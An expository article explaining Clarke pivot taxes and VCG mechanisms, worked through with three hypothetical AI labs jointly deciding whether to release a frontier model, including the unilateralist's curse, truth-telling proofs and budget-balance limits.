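# Pivot taxes and VCG mechanisms for a joint decision to release or hold a frontier AI model

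## A joint release decision and why reports can mislead

The pivot tax is a payment rule for group decisions. Each member reports, in money, what a proposal is worth to it. The group goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero, and a member whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes the others. Edward Clarke published the idea in 1971, and Theodore Groves published a more general version in 1973. The idea goes back to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions, so economists call the family of such rules Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

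The pivot tax is usually illustrated with a town deciding whether to build a bridge. The same rule could in principle govern a joint decision by several AI developers ("labs") to release or hold back a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Each lab knows its own stakes best, and a lab with a strong interest in the outcome has a reason to misstate them.

### Release as a public project

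A town must either build a bridge for all its residents or for none of them. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call this kind of choice a public project problem: a group must decide whether to carry out a project, and the decision affects every member. Some people may be worse off with the project, such as a resident whose quiet street becomes the approach road.

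A model release has the same form. When one lab releases a new model, its rivals face a stronger competitor, and people outside the industry are affected by how customers use it. The two options are release and hold. Hold is the status quo and counts as zero for every lab, so a lab's stake in release is its gain or loss compared with hold. In the textbook case, the residents mostly want the bridge and argue over its cost, but labs normally have opposed interests because one company's launch tends to take business from another.

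A model release differs from a town's bridge in that a lab with a finished model can release it alone, while the town has to act together to build the bridge.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one of several agents can take a step that affects them all. In their model, nobody knows the step's true value for the common good. Each agent estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so a harmful step happens if even a single agent overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

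If each of N labs has an independent probability p of wrongly judging an unsafe model safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If five labs can each release a comparable unsafe model, and each has a 10% chance of judging it safe, all five judge correctly with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one lab releases the model is therefore about 41%. With ten labs it would be about 65%. The risk grows even if each lab is as careful as before, because the most optimistic lab is the one that releases, and adding labs makes it more likely that this lab is badly wrong.

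The 41% figure depends on the labs' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the figure would fall back towards 10%.

This leads people to propose a joint decision. Suppose the same five labs voted and the majority's decision bound them all. An unsafe model would then get out only if at least three of the five were wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote among those able to act as one remedy, and in their five-agent calculations it does nearly as well as a decision-maker who knows the true value. A collective halt also has a loose precedent. American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

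Other remedies leave each agent to decide alone. The labs could share their data first, though people often still disagree when fully briefed. Each lab could also correct for the curse privately, by reasoning that its choice matters only if every other lab has decided against release, which would be evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic. In one version of the model (true values and errors both drawn from a standard normal distribution), a lone agent would act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. An agent that makes this correction largely escapes the curse, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the calculation.

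A joint decision can also fail in the opposite direction, by holding back a good model. If release needs every lab's consent, one unduly pessimistic lab can block it. With five labs that each err independently 10% of the time, this happens 41% of the time. The argument for deciding jointly therefore doesn't support requiring unanimity. The paper's example of this problem is the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

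How much this theory matters in practice is debatable. Some unilateral acts look good in hindsight, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but points out that existing institutions already weaken the curse in many fields. For example, an over-optimistic drug researcher does little harm because later trials are meant to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that future AI combines all three.

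The original paper explicitly assumes that all agents want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. This assumption is the harder difficulty for a release decision, because labs have revenue and market position at stake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers of this sort, racing for a prize. The cost of a shared catastrophe reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally, so its size doesn't affect a developer's choice between leading and following. If a developer believes its own safeguards are better than its rival's, it wants to move sooner the worse it thinks the catastrophe would be. A planner who added up the welfare of all the players would count the cost in full.

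Self-interest therefore strengthens the case for a joint decision but also makes one harder to run. Companies with money at stake will give whatever answers serve them, instead of the honest judgments that well-meaning agents would contribute to a vote.

### Values, payments and truthful reports

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with this difficulty. Its founder, Leonid Hurwicz, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). For the labs, a mechanism is a rule that turns their reports into a decision and, where it allows them, transfers, which are payments to or from a lab. The designer might be a regulator or an office that the labs set up themselves. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats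 a regulator as the designer and the model providers as the agents with private information.

Each lab reports its release value, which is how much release is worth to it in money compared with hold. The value is negative if release harms the lab. A lab with a release value of +$30 billion would pay up to $30 billion for the release to go ahead, and at exactly that price it would be indifferent between release and hold. A lab with a release value of −$12 billion would need $12 billion in compensation to be indifferent.

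This way of measuring stakes assumes that labs have quasi-linear preferences, meaning that a lab's payoff is the value it places on the outcome plus the money it receives. If v is a lab's release value and t is the transfer it receives (negative if it pays), its payoff is v + t under release and t under hold. A billion dollars is therefore worth the same to a lab whichever way the decision goes and however rich the lab already is. This assumption is tolerable for a large company facing a modest bill, but much less so for a company that the bill might bankrupt.

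The basic theory also assumes private values, meaning that a lab's release value does not depend on what other labs know. If Lab B puts its loss at 12 billion because it expects to lose certain customers, nothing Lab A knows would change that figure. The assumption fails if B's figure depends partly on a guess about how dangerous the model is and A has the test results, so that case needs separate treatment.

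A dominant strategy is a choice that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. A rule is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. Formally, let d be 1 for release and 0 for hold. The rule is strategy-proof if no lab can raise its own v × d + t by reporting something other than v, whatever the others report. This standard is demanding but useful, because a lab can decide what to report without learning its rivals' values or predicting how they will misreport them.

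Real companies would negotiate over weeks, but by the revelation principle, little is lost by considering only mechanisms that ask each lab for a number. Nisan explains why in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Suppose some procedure gives every lab a dominant strategy. A clerk could instead ask each lab for its release value and play the best strategy for a lab with that value in the old procedure. Lying would only make the clerk play a strategy meant for a lab with a different value, so no lab gains by lying, and the decision and payments stay the same. Therefore, if no truthful reporting rule can achieve a goal, no other procedure can achieve it in dominant strategies.

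### Three labs and a total of eight billion

A good decision is to release if the release values sum to more than zero, and otherwise to hold. *Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture notes, calls a decision rule efficient if it always picks the option with the highest total value for the participants. The two conditions are equivalent here because the value of hold is fixed at zero and the labs hold if there is a tie.

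In an illustrative example with three labs, Lab A built the model and expects to gain $30 billion from its release, while Lab B would lose $12 billion and Lab C $10 billion. The sum is 30 − 12 − 10 = +8 billion dollars, so release is the correct decision under the benchmark.

The usual argument for B and C to accept a sum as the test is that a positive total leaves room for compensation. A could give B 12 billion and C 10 billion and still keep 8 billion, leaving nobody worse off than under hold. A majority vote would reject release two to one, because it gives each party one vote whether it stands to lose 12 billion, like B, or gain 30 billion, like A. But the benchmark does not require anyone to pay the compensation, and without it B and C lose from a decision that is efficient for the three together.

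This assumes that somebody knows all three values. Suppose instead that nobody does, and the labs adopt the obvious rule, in which each lab reports its release value, an official adds the reports, and the labs release the model if the sum is positive. Nobody pays anything. Osborne and Rubinstein use this rule as their example of one that is not strategy-proof, and the three-lab example illustrates why.

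| Reports of A, B and C | Sum | Decision | True result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30, −12, −10 | +8 | release | +30, −12, −10 |
| +30, −40, −10 | −20 | hold | 0, 0, 0 |
| +60, −40, −10 | +10 | release | +30, −12, −10 |
| +60, −100, −10 | −50 | hold | 0, 0, 0 |

With honest reports, B loses 12 billion. If B reports −40 instead, the sum falls to −20, the decision flips to hold, and B is 12 billion better off than if it had been honest. Any report of −20 or lower would have had the same effect. The three labs together are 8 billion worse off. A can respond by reporting +60, which brings the sum back above zero, and B can respond to that with −100. Whatever number A chooses, some possible reports by the others would make a larger one better, so A has no dominant strategy, truthful or otherwise.

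Capping the reports stops labs from escalating them but does not make them truthful. Suppose each lab must report a number between −100 and +100. A lab loses nothing by exaggerating to the limit and sometimes gains, so A reports +100 while B and C each report −100. The sum is −100, so the decision is to hold. This is in effect a majority vote, and the official no longer learns how much each lab cares, which was the reason for asking for numbers.

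The parties can exaggerate without paying for it, and some simple ways of charging them only change how they misreport. Suppose A must compensate the others for the losses they report. B then has a reason to report −19 instead of −12, because the sum is still +1, release goes ahead, and B collects 7 billion more than its true loss. If C does the same and reports −17, the sum drops to −6 and a release worth 8 billion to the group is blocked. Now suppose instead that A must pay whatever value it reports. It will lower its report towards 23, the lowest whole number that still secures release, and if it underestimates the losses the others report, it will go too low. Nisan describes the same two failures in an auction, where bidders exaggerate if the winner gets the item free and understate if the winner pays its own bid.

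Economists worried first about understatement. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no system could reliably provide the right amount of a public good, such as clean air or national defence, because each person can escape a share of the cost by sending "false signals" of having little interest in it. Economists generally agreed with him until about 1970, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Clarke and Groves surprised them by finding payments that make honesty a dominant strategy, provided that preferences are quasi-linear. Under the pivot tax, the amount a lab pays depends on the others' reports rather than on the size of its own.

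### Who is missing from the sum

Even a rule that led every lab to report truthfully would add up only the labs' values and leave out the public's. If the release in the example exposed everyone else to expected harm worth 20 billion dollars, the total for society would be 8 − 20 = −12 billion, so release would be efficient for the labs but the wrong choice overall. The labs could also wrongly hold a model. A cheap and useful model might benefit its users by far more than rival labs would lose, but the labs would still hold it if their own values summed to less than zero.

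Bostrom and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their own remedy. They imagine three agents able to take some step. Two of them favour it, but it would affect millions of other people, almost all of whom think it harmful. The three would vote to go ahead. A poll of those able to act can also lean towards acting because someone who concluded early on that the technology was a bad idea may never have built the capacity to use it, and so has no vote. For AI, that would describe a company that chose not to train such models. They also raise a reason to narrow the group, asking whether a participant that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have any say in the decision.

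The public could be added as another participant. Nisan does something similar for the bridge, adding a player called "government" that reports the construction cost, which the project's value must exceed. If the added player reported a public cost of 20 billion, the three labs' +8 would fall short and the decision would be to hold. But unlike the bridge's construction cost, the public's release value for a frontier model is unknown, and whoever reported it on the public's behalf might have interests of their own.

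Money is also an uneven measure of harm when people differ greatly in wealth. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a project that benefits two rich people slightly, though each would pay 100 for it, and badly hurts 99 poor people who can each afford only 1 to prevent it. The sum is 200 − 99 = 101, so the project should go ahead under the benchmark, even though the result may seem unjust. Three large companies may be similar enough in wealth for their dollars to be comparable, but a sum of willingness to pay would count their interests far more heavily than those of the people their models affect.

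## How the pivot tax makes truth-telling a dominant strategy

Vickrey, Clarke and Groves worked on different problems, and none of them started from a yes-or-no decision. Vickrey's 1961 paper studied markets for private goods, where buyers and sellers can gain by misstating what they want. Tideman and Tullock (1976) explain in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* that, under his solution, people report their true supply and demand because each is paid the net gain that their report brings to everyone else in the market. Vickrey noted that these payments would create a deficit, and he did not discuss public goods. The best-known application of his idea is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes that price as the item's value to the person who goes without it.

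Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, asked how much of a public good a group should buy. In his scheme, each person is assigned a share of the cost in advance and reports how much each further unit is worth to them. A person whose report only matches the assigned share pays that share of the cost of whatever quantity the others want. A person whose report increases the quantity also pays the cost of the extra units, minus the value the others reported for those units. If the report reduces the quantity, the person normally gets a rebate calculated the same way.

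*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) considers a company whose head office makes decisions for several divisions. Each manager knows the local conditions best and may be able to raise the division's profit by sending head office false information. Under Groves's scheme, a division keeps its own profit and receives an amount equal to the profits that head office expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. A manager who maximises this sum also maximises the whole company's profit. Groves proved that honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no manager gains by lying if the others are honest. The pivot tax gives a stronger result, because honesty is best whatever the others do.

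Clarke's work had made little impact by 1976, which Tideman and Tullock blamed partly on his difficult writing style. They argued for using the tax in public decisions generally because, unlike a majority vote, it takes account of how much people care. They also expected the taxes to be tiny in a large electorate, and estimated a total of about $2,000 if all US citizens voted on the annual federal budget this way. Taxes are much larger in a small group, where a single report often changes the result.

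### The rule in four steps

For a joint release decision, the rule works as follows:

1. Each lab submits a sealed report of its release value, positive or negative.
2. An official adds up the reports.
3. The labs release the model if the total is above zero, and otherwise hold.
4. The official then goes through the labs one at a time, adding up the reports of all the others. If the others' total would have led to a different decision, the lab is pivotal and pays the size of that total. Every other lab pays nothing.

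In the example from the previous section, Lab A gains $30 billion from release, Lab B loses $12 billion and Lab C loses $10 billion. If all three report honestly, the total is +$8 billion and the decision is release. Without A, the total would be −$22 billion and the decision would be hold, so A is pivotal and pays $22 billion. Without B the total would be +$20 billion, and without C it would be +$18 billion. Release would go ahead in both cases, so B and C pay nothing. After paying, A has a net gain of $8 billion. B still loses $12 billion and C still loses $10 billion, because they don't receive A's payment.

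### The Groves payment and the Clarke term

The pivot tax is one member of the larger VCG family. Let v_i be lab i's true release value and r_i the value it reports. As before, d is 1 for release and 0 for hold. Let S_i be the sum of the reports of every lab except i. A Groves mechanism releases the model when r_i + S_i is above zero, and gives lab i the transfer

t_i = S_i × d + h_i

The first part, S_i × d, is the value the other labs reported for the chosen option, which is S_i under release and zero under hold. The second part, h_i, can be any amount that depends only on the other labs' reports, and each choice of h_i gives a different VCG mechanism.

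The simplest choice is h_i = 0. In the example, A would pay 22 billion, B would receive 20 billion and C would receive 18 billion. After these transfers, A has 30 − 22 = 8, B has −12 + 20 = 8 and C has −10 + 18 = 8. Each lab ends up with the group's total of 8 billion, so each wants the decision that maximizes this total. However, somebody outside the group would have to contribute 16 billion.

Clarke's version avoids the need for outside money by setting

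h_i = −max(S_i, 0)

Here max(S_i, 0) is the larger of S_i and zero, which is the best result the other labs could reach if they decided without lab i. Adding the two parts gives the pivot tax:

| Decision without lab i | Actual decision | Lab i's transfer |
|---|---|---|
| release (S_i above 0) | release | S_i − S_i = 0 |
| release (S_i above 0) | hold | 0 − S_i, so it pays S_i |
| hold (S_i at or below 0) | release | S_i − 0, so it pays the size of S_i |
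| hold (S_i at or below 0) | hold | 0 − 0 = 0 |

### The proof

Lab i's payoff is the value it places on the decision plus its transfer:

v_i × d + t_i = v_i × d + S_i × d + h_i = (v_i + S_i) × d + h_i

The lab cannot change h_i, which depends only on the others' reports. It cannot change v_i or S_i either. Its report affects its payoff only through the decision d.

The remaining term, (v_i + S_i) × d, is the group's total at the chosen option, counting lab i at its true value and the others at their reported values. The lab does best under release if v_i + S_i is positive, does best under hold if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero.

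If the lab reports honestly, then r_i = v_i, and the rule releases the model exactly when v_i + S_i is above zero. The rule therefore picks the best option for the lab. A false report either leaves the decision and the lab's payoff unchanged or switches the decision to an option that is no better for the lab. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

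Tideman and Tullock explain the same result as an offer at a fixed price. The others' reports add up to −22 billion, so A can have hold for nothing or release for 22 billion. The official uses A's report to see which option A prefers, but the report doesn't affect the price. A pays 22 billion whether it reports 23 or 30, so understating its value saves nothing and risks losing a release it wants.

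The proof relies on the earlier assumptions of quasi-linear preferences and private values, and it also requires the labs' reports to be sealed. Suppose C could see A's report first and had threatened to report −100 if A reported more than 25. A would then do better to report 24, which secures release at the usual price of 22. Carrying out the threat would cost C 18 billion to avoid a loss of 10 billion, so C would have no reason to do it. Clarke similarly argued that a "leader" cannot manipulate a "follower" who reports the truth, which is the follower's best policy anyway. Sealed reports remove the need to rely on this reasoning.

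### What lying now costs

In the previous section, B blocked the release by reporting −40, and A responded by reporting +60. The pivot tax changes the outcome of each step.

| Reports of A, B and C | Sum | Decision | Tax | Payoffs of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30, −12, −10 | +8 | release | A pays 22 | +8, −12, −10 |
| +30, −40, −10 | −20 | hold | B pays 20 | 0, −20, 0 |
| +60, −40, −10 | +10 | release | A pays 50 | −20, −12, −10 |
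| +60, −100, −10 | −50 | hold | B pays 50 | 0, −50, 0 |

If B alone lies and reports −40, it still stops the release. But A and C together reported +20, so B pays 20 billion to avoid a harm of 12 billion. That leaves B 8 billion worse off than if it had told the truth, the same amount the group would have gained from release. If A then raises its report to +60, it pays 50 billion for a release worth 30 billion to it. Neither lab gains by exaggerating, whether or not the other does.

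C gains 10 billion from B's lie without paying anything, which matters once labs can plan their lies together.

### When the objectors pay

More than one lab can be pivotal at once. In Tideman and Tullock's first example, two voters offer $30 and $40 for one option and a third offers $60 for the other. The first option wins, but it would have lost by $20 without the $30 offer and by $30 without the $40 offer, so the two voters pay $20 and $30 respectively.

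Labs that oppose a release can also owe the tax. Suppose that A still gains 30 billion, but B would lose 20 billion and C 15 billion. The total is 30 − 20 − 15 = −5, so the decision is hold. A is not pivotal, because B and C would have chosen hold without it. Without B, the total would be +15 and the model would be released, so B pays 15 billion. Without C, the total would be +10, so C pays 10 billion. Each is still 5 billion better off than if the model had been released.

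B and C could reasonably object to this. Hold is the status quo, yet B ends up 15 billion and C 10 billion worse off than if A had never proposed the release. A pays nothing, although its model would have cost them 35 billion in total. The tax also does not rise with the harm. If B stood to lose 35 billion and C 32 billion, each loss alone would outweigh A's gain, so neither lab would be pivotal and neither would pay.

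Tideman and Tullock defend this rule by arguing that participants have no right to the status quo, only an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". A participant gets the others' decision for free and has to pay to change it. They accept that this could lead to confiscation. For example, a resident could lose a house if neighbours valued a new park on the site more than the resident valued the house. They expect people to adopt constitutional limits on what can come to a vote, such as requiring that the owner receive reasonable compensation under any such proposal. A similar limit for labs might bar votes on releasing any model that had failed an agreed safety test, so that nobody would have to pay to block its release.

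B and C compete with A and could easily present a commercial objection as caution. If blocking were free, B could report −40, as in the original example, and stop a release worth 8 billion to the group. With a charge of 20 billion, B has a reason to block only if release would cost it more than that.

This defence works less well for a lab that objects on the public's behalf. Suppose B would lose only 2 billion in business, but would give up another 18 billion to spare the public some harm. Its honest report is still −20, and it pays 15 billion to protect people who pay nothing. A lab with the same business interests and no concern for the public would report −2 and pay nothing. The tax therefore penalises concern for the public, which is a reason to count harm to the public separately instead of relying on a lab to report it.

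### Many reports give the same result

Truthful reporting is never worse than lying, but a false report often gives the same payoff. In the original example, A could report anything above 22, B anything above −20, and C anything above −18 without changing its own payoff.

This still makes the truth the only fully safe report. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, call a strategy weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The truth weakly dominates every false report. If A reports 60 instead of 30, it loses whenever the others' total is between −60 and −30, because it pays a tax of more than 30 for a release worth only 30 to it. If A reports 25, it loses whenever the others' total is between −30 and −25, because it misses a release worth more to it than the tax. A lab that cannot predict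 the others' reports therefore has a good reason to be honest.

A lab that can predict them may have no such reason, and the group can then make the wrong decision. Take the second example, where the true values are +30, −20 and −15 and the right decision is hold. Suppose the labs report +35, −15 and −10. The sum is +10, so they release the model, and A pays 25 billion for a release worth 30 billion to it. No lab can do better by changing its report alone. To force a hold, B would have to pay 25 billion to avoid a loss of 20 billion, and C would have to pay 20 billion to avoid a loss of 15 billion. If any one lab switched to the truth, the sum would be +5 and they would still release the model. The three false reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the release makes the group 5 billion worse off.

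In some mechanisms, which Homma and colleagues call "secure", all Nash equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the dominant strategies. The pivot tax is not secure, so it can also have equilibria with different outcomes. The proof shows that honesty is a lab's safest choice, but experiments are needed to test whether people recognise this.

### Whether a different payment would work

Given the complaint about charging objectors, could some other payment do the same job? Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that any mechanism that gives everyone a dominant strategy and always leads to an efficient decision must belong to the Groves family. Their theorem applies when participants' values are unrestricted.

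The reasoning is short when there are only two options. Hold the other labs' reports fixed, so that their total is S. Lab i's transfer can depend on the decision, but it cannot otherwise depend on the lab's own report. If two reports led to the same decision and one brought a larger transfer, the lab would always choose that one, whether or not it was true. So there are just two possible transfers, t(release) and t(hold). The lab prefers release if

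v_i + t(release) > t(hold)

which is the same as v_i > t(hold) − t(release). An efficient rule must choose release when v_i > −S. If v_i can take any value near −S, the two conditions agree only when

t(release) = t(hold) + S

This is the Groves payment, with t(hold) in the place of h_i.

The argument can fail if there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose everyone knew that A's release value was either 15 or 30 billion, and the others' total was −22 billion. A price of 18 billion would work as well as 22 billion, because A would accept either price if its value were 30 billion and refuse both if it were 15 billion. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the Groves family remains the only solution on a limited range of values if the range is smoothly connected, meaning that it is possible to move gradually between any two sets of values without leaving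 the range. A continuous range of release values, such as everything from −50 to +50 billion, meets this condition.

This limits what a designer can do for the objectors. In the second example, the net value of release to everyone except B is +15 billion, so B's transfer must be 15 billion higher under release than under hold. The designer can charge B 15 billion under hold, have somebody pay B 15 billion under release, or combine a smaller charge and a smaller payment that total 15 billion. To remove the gap, the designer would have to give up either efficient decisions or truth-telling as a dominant strategy.

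### A hurdle for harm to the public

One way to include the public in the decision is to set a hurdle, K, and have the labs release the model only if their reports add up to more than K. For the public harm of 20 billion dollars in the previous section's example, K = 20.

The rule stays strategy-proof if the tax takes the hurdle into account. The hurdle works like the public participant suggested in the previous section, with a fixed report of −K and no payments of its own. In every formula, S_i − K replaces S_i, and lab i's payoff becomes

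(v_i + S_i − K) × d − max(S_i − K, 0)

The lab cannot affect K or S_i, so the earlier proof still applies. If the lab reports honestly, the model is released exactly when v_i + S_i is above K, which is also when the lab prefers release at the price it faces.

With a hurdle of 20, the labs hold the model in the original example and nobody pays a tax. The total would be +20 without B and +18 without C, and neither exceeds the hurdle. If A's release value were 50 billion instead of 30 billion, the total would be +28 and the labs would release the model. A would then pay 42 billion, with 22 billion for the losses of B and C and 20 billion for the harm to the public, and would again keep 8 billion.

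The hurdle also addresses part of the objectors' complaint. In the second example, B and C paid 15 and 10 billion to block a release. With a hurdle of 20, the same release fails and they pay nothing, because neither is pivotal. A low hurdle does not always eliminate these payments. In the original example, a hurdle of 10 would stop the release, but B would pay 10 billion and C 8 billion, because leaving out either one would push the total past the hurdle.

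Homma and colleagues use a construction cost as the hurdle. In their example, two people decide whether to build something that costs 20 and is worth 9 to one of them and 13 to the other. The combined value of 22 exceeds the cost, so the two build it and pay 10 each. The person who values it at 13 also pays a tax of 1, because building it leaves the other person 1 worse off, paying 10 for something worth 9.

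For a model, the hurdle depends on an estimate of public harm, which would have to come from a regulator or another independent body. If the labs set it, A could argue for a low hurdle and its rivals for a high one without paying for the effect, and the tax would no longer stop them from exaggerating. No lab's report could be allowed to change the estimate, and the simplest safeguard is to fix it before the labs report. If the estimate relies on safety tests that the labs supply, they can influence the hurdle through the test results, and the proof that truth-telling is a dominant strategy no longer covers everything they say.

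The same body could set a negative hurdle if it expected the public to benefit. With K = −10, the labs would release the model in the second example even though their own total was −5. The body would also need to tell the labs what the hurdle covered, because if B included its concern for the public in its report, the same harm could count twice.

### Weights and further options

A designer can also give some labs more influence than others. Each lab's report is multiplied by a fixed positive weight, w_i, and the labs release the model if the weighted total is above zero. For lab i, let W_i be the weighted total of the others' reports. Its transfer is then

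t_i = (W_i × d − max(W_i, 0)) / w_i

and its payoff is

((w_i × v_i + W_i) × d − max(W_i, 0)) / w_i

The lab again does best when the rule uses its true value, so reporting that value truthfully remains a dominant strategy. Dividing by w_i converts the weighted total back into the lab's own dollars.

Suppose that B and C each have a weight of 2 and A has a weight of 1. With the original values, the weighted total is 30 − 24 − 20 = −14, so the decision changes to hold. Without B the weighted total would be +10, so B pays 10 / 2 = 5 billion. Without C it would be +6, so C pays 3 billion. A larger weight gives a lab more influence and lowers the tax it pays for using that influence. The labs would fight over the weights, so someone else would have to fix them before the labs report their values. Holding also gives up a release worth 8 billion to the three labs together, so the decision is no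 longer efficient by the original standard.

Weights might still be useful when participants differ greatly in wealth, as in the earlier case of two rich people outweighing 99 poor ones.

The pivot tax also works when labs have more than two options, such as releasing a model only to approved customers. The group picks the option with the highest total value, and each participant pays the others' highest total for any option minus the others' total for the chosen one. In an example from Tideman and Tullock, three options have totals of $90, $80 and $70, so the group picks the first. One voter values the first option at $50, the second at $20 and the third at nothing. Without that voter, the totals would be $40, $60 and $70, and the third option would win. The voter therefore pays $70 − $40 = $30 and is $20 better off than if they had abstained.

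The designer has fewer strategy-proof rules to choose from when there are more options. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that when there are at least three options and people can place any values on them, payments can make a rule strategy-proof only if it picks the option with the highest weighted total of those values, after a fixed amount is added to or subtracted from each option's total. A hurdle is one such fixed amount. Other strategy-proof rules, including a simple majority vote, are possible when the only options are release and hold.

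## Where the tax money goes and who would agree to pay it

In the running example, release is worth $8 billion to the three labs together, and Lab A pays a pivot tax of $22 billion to get it. If that money leaves the group, the labs' combined payoff is 8 − 22 = −14 billion dollars, compared with zero under hold. Release is efficient, but the labs would have been $14 billion better off if nobody had proposed it.

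The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy does not rule this out, because it compares one lab's payoffs under different reports and does not address the group's total payoff.

### Why the labs cannot simply have it back

B and C lose from the release, so the official could compensate them by splitting A's tax in proportion to the losses they report. Each would then receive exactly the loss it reported. This is the compensation rule from the first section, which gave them both a reason to exaggerate.

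Splitting the tax equally has the same flaw. B would get 11 billion if it reported honestly and 14.5 billion if it reported −19, because exaggerating would raise A's tax from 22 to 29 billion. Returning all the money to A would cancel the tax, and A could again exaggerate for free.

A refund is safe only if the lab that receives it cannot change its size. A's tax is the sum of the losses that B and C report, so either of them can change it.

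### Why no payment formula balances the budget

A cleverer formula cannot solve the problem completely. Suppose there are only two labs, with release values v1 and v2 that can lie anywhere in a continuous range. As the previous section explained, a strategy-proof rule that always decides efficiently must then use Groves payments:

t1 = v2 × d + h1(v2)

t2 = v1 × d + h2(v1)

Budget balance means that t1 + t2 = 0. The labs release the model exactly when v1 + v2 is above zero, so (v1 + v2) × d equals max(v1 + v2, 0). Writing f for −h2 and g for −h1, budget balance requires

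max(v1 + v2, 0) = f(v1) + g(v2)

for every pair of values. Four pairs are enough to show that this is impossible.

| v1 | v2 | max(v1 + v2, 0) | What budget balance requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | f(1) + g(1) = 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | f(−1) + g(−1) = 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | f(1) + g(−1) = 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | f(−1) + g(1) = 0 |

Adding the first two rows gives f(1) + f(−1) + g(1) + g(−1) = 2. Adding the last two rows gives 0 for the same sum, so no functions f and g can satisfy both equations.

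A similar argument works for three labs if each can have a value of +2 or −1. Budget balance now requires 2 × max(total, 0) to equal a sum of three terms, each of which ignores one lab's value. Suppose we add up each side of this equation over the eight combinations of values, with a minus sign whenever an odd number of labs have −1. Each of the three terms cancels out, because changing the value it ignores reverses the sign and leaves the term the same. But 2 × max(total, 0) is 12 when all three labs have +2, 6 in each of the three cases with a single −1, and 0 otherwise, so its signed sum is 12 − 3 × 6 = −6. The budget therefore cannot balance for every combination.

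Green and Laffont's *Incentives in Public Decision-Making* (1979) established that no strategy-proof rule (one that participants cannot manipulate) can make every public decision efficiently and always balance its budget. Hurwicz and Walker found other proofs. Walker's *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (1980) also showed that, in a broad class of decisions, any strategy-proof rule falls short of the best outcome for virtually every combination of preferences. Hurwicz and Walker's *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (1990) extended this to economies in which people trade ordinary goods. The failure is less pervasive in a plain choice between release and hold, because the pivot tax collects nothing when no lab is pivotal. For example, if all three labs wanted the release, it would go ahead and none of them would pay the tax.

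The budget can balance in one known case, where a group chooses an amount instead of answering yes or no. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) discusses participants who each value an amount K of a public good at θK − K²/2, where θ is private information. The best K is the average θ, and the highest total value is the square of the sum of the θs, divided by twice the number of participants. Expanding the square gives terms that each involve at most two people's θs. In a group of three or more, every term leaves somebody out, and that person can pay or receive it without gaining a reason to misreport their θ. In a group of two, the product of the two θs involves everyone, so the budget cannot balance. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that this is the only interesting case in which balance is possible.

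### Charging nothing under hold

The objectors in the second example, where the values were +30, −20 and −15, had a different complaint, which was that they had to pay just to keep the status quo. A designer can remove these charges by setting h_i to zero, so that no money moves under hold. In the original example, however, this version of the rule needs 16 billion from an outsider.

Any Groves rule that never charges a lab under hold needs a subsidy at least this large. Lab i's transfer under hold is h_i, so h_i cannot be negative there. Whatever the other labs report, lab i could report a value low enough to cause a hold, and since h_i does not depend on lab i's report, it cannot be negative under release either. Each lab must therefore receive at least the others' reported total whenever they release the model. Summed over three labs, this counts every release value twice, so the outsider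 pays at least 2 × 8 = 16 billion. For n labs, the minimum subsidy is n − 1 times the total value of release.

The subsidy is largest for releases that the labs would favour without it. If each of the three labs stood to gain 10 billion from a harmless model, they would all favour releasing it, and the outsider would have to pay them 60 billion. A fixed entry fee could cover some of the cost without affecting anyone's incentives, but the labs would again have to pay when the model is held.

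### Refunding part of the tax

Other economists and computer scientists accept that the budget cannot balance and try to return as much of the tax as possible. Bailey made an early proposal in 1997, and Cavallo published a general method in 2006. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) summarises Cavallo's rule. For each participant, the official works out the smallest total tax that could arise given the others' reports, and pays the participant an equal share of that minimum. This payment doesn't depend on the participant's own report, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. In a single-item auction with many bidders, the method returns nearly all the money.

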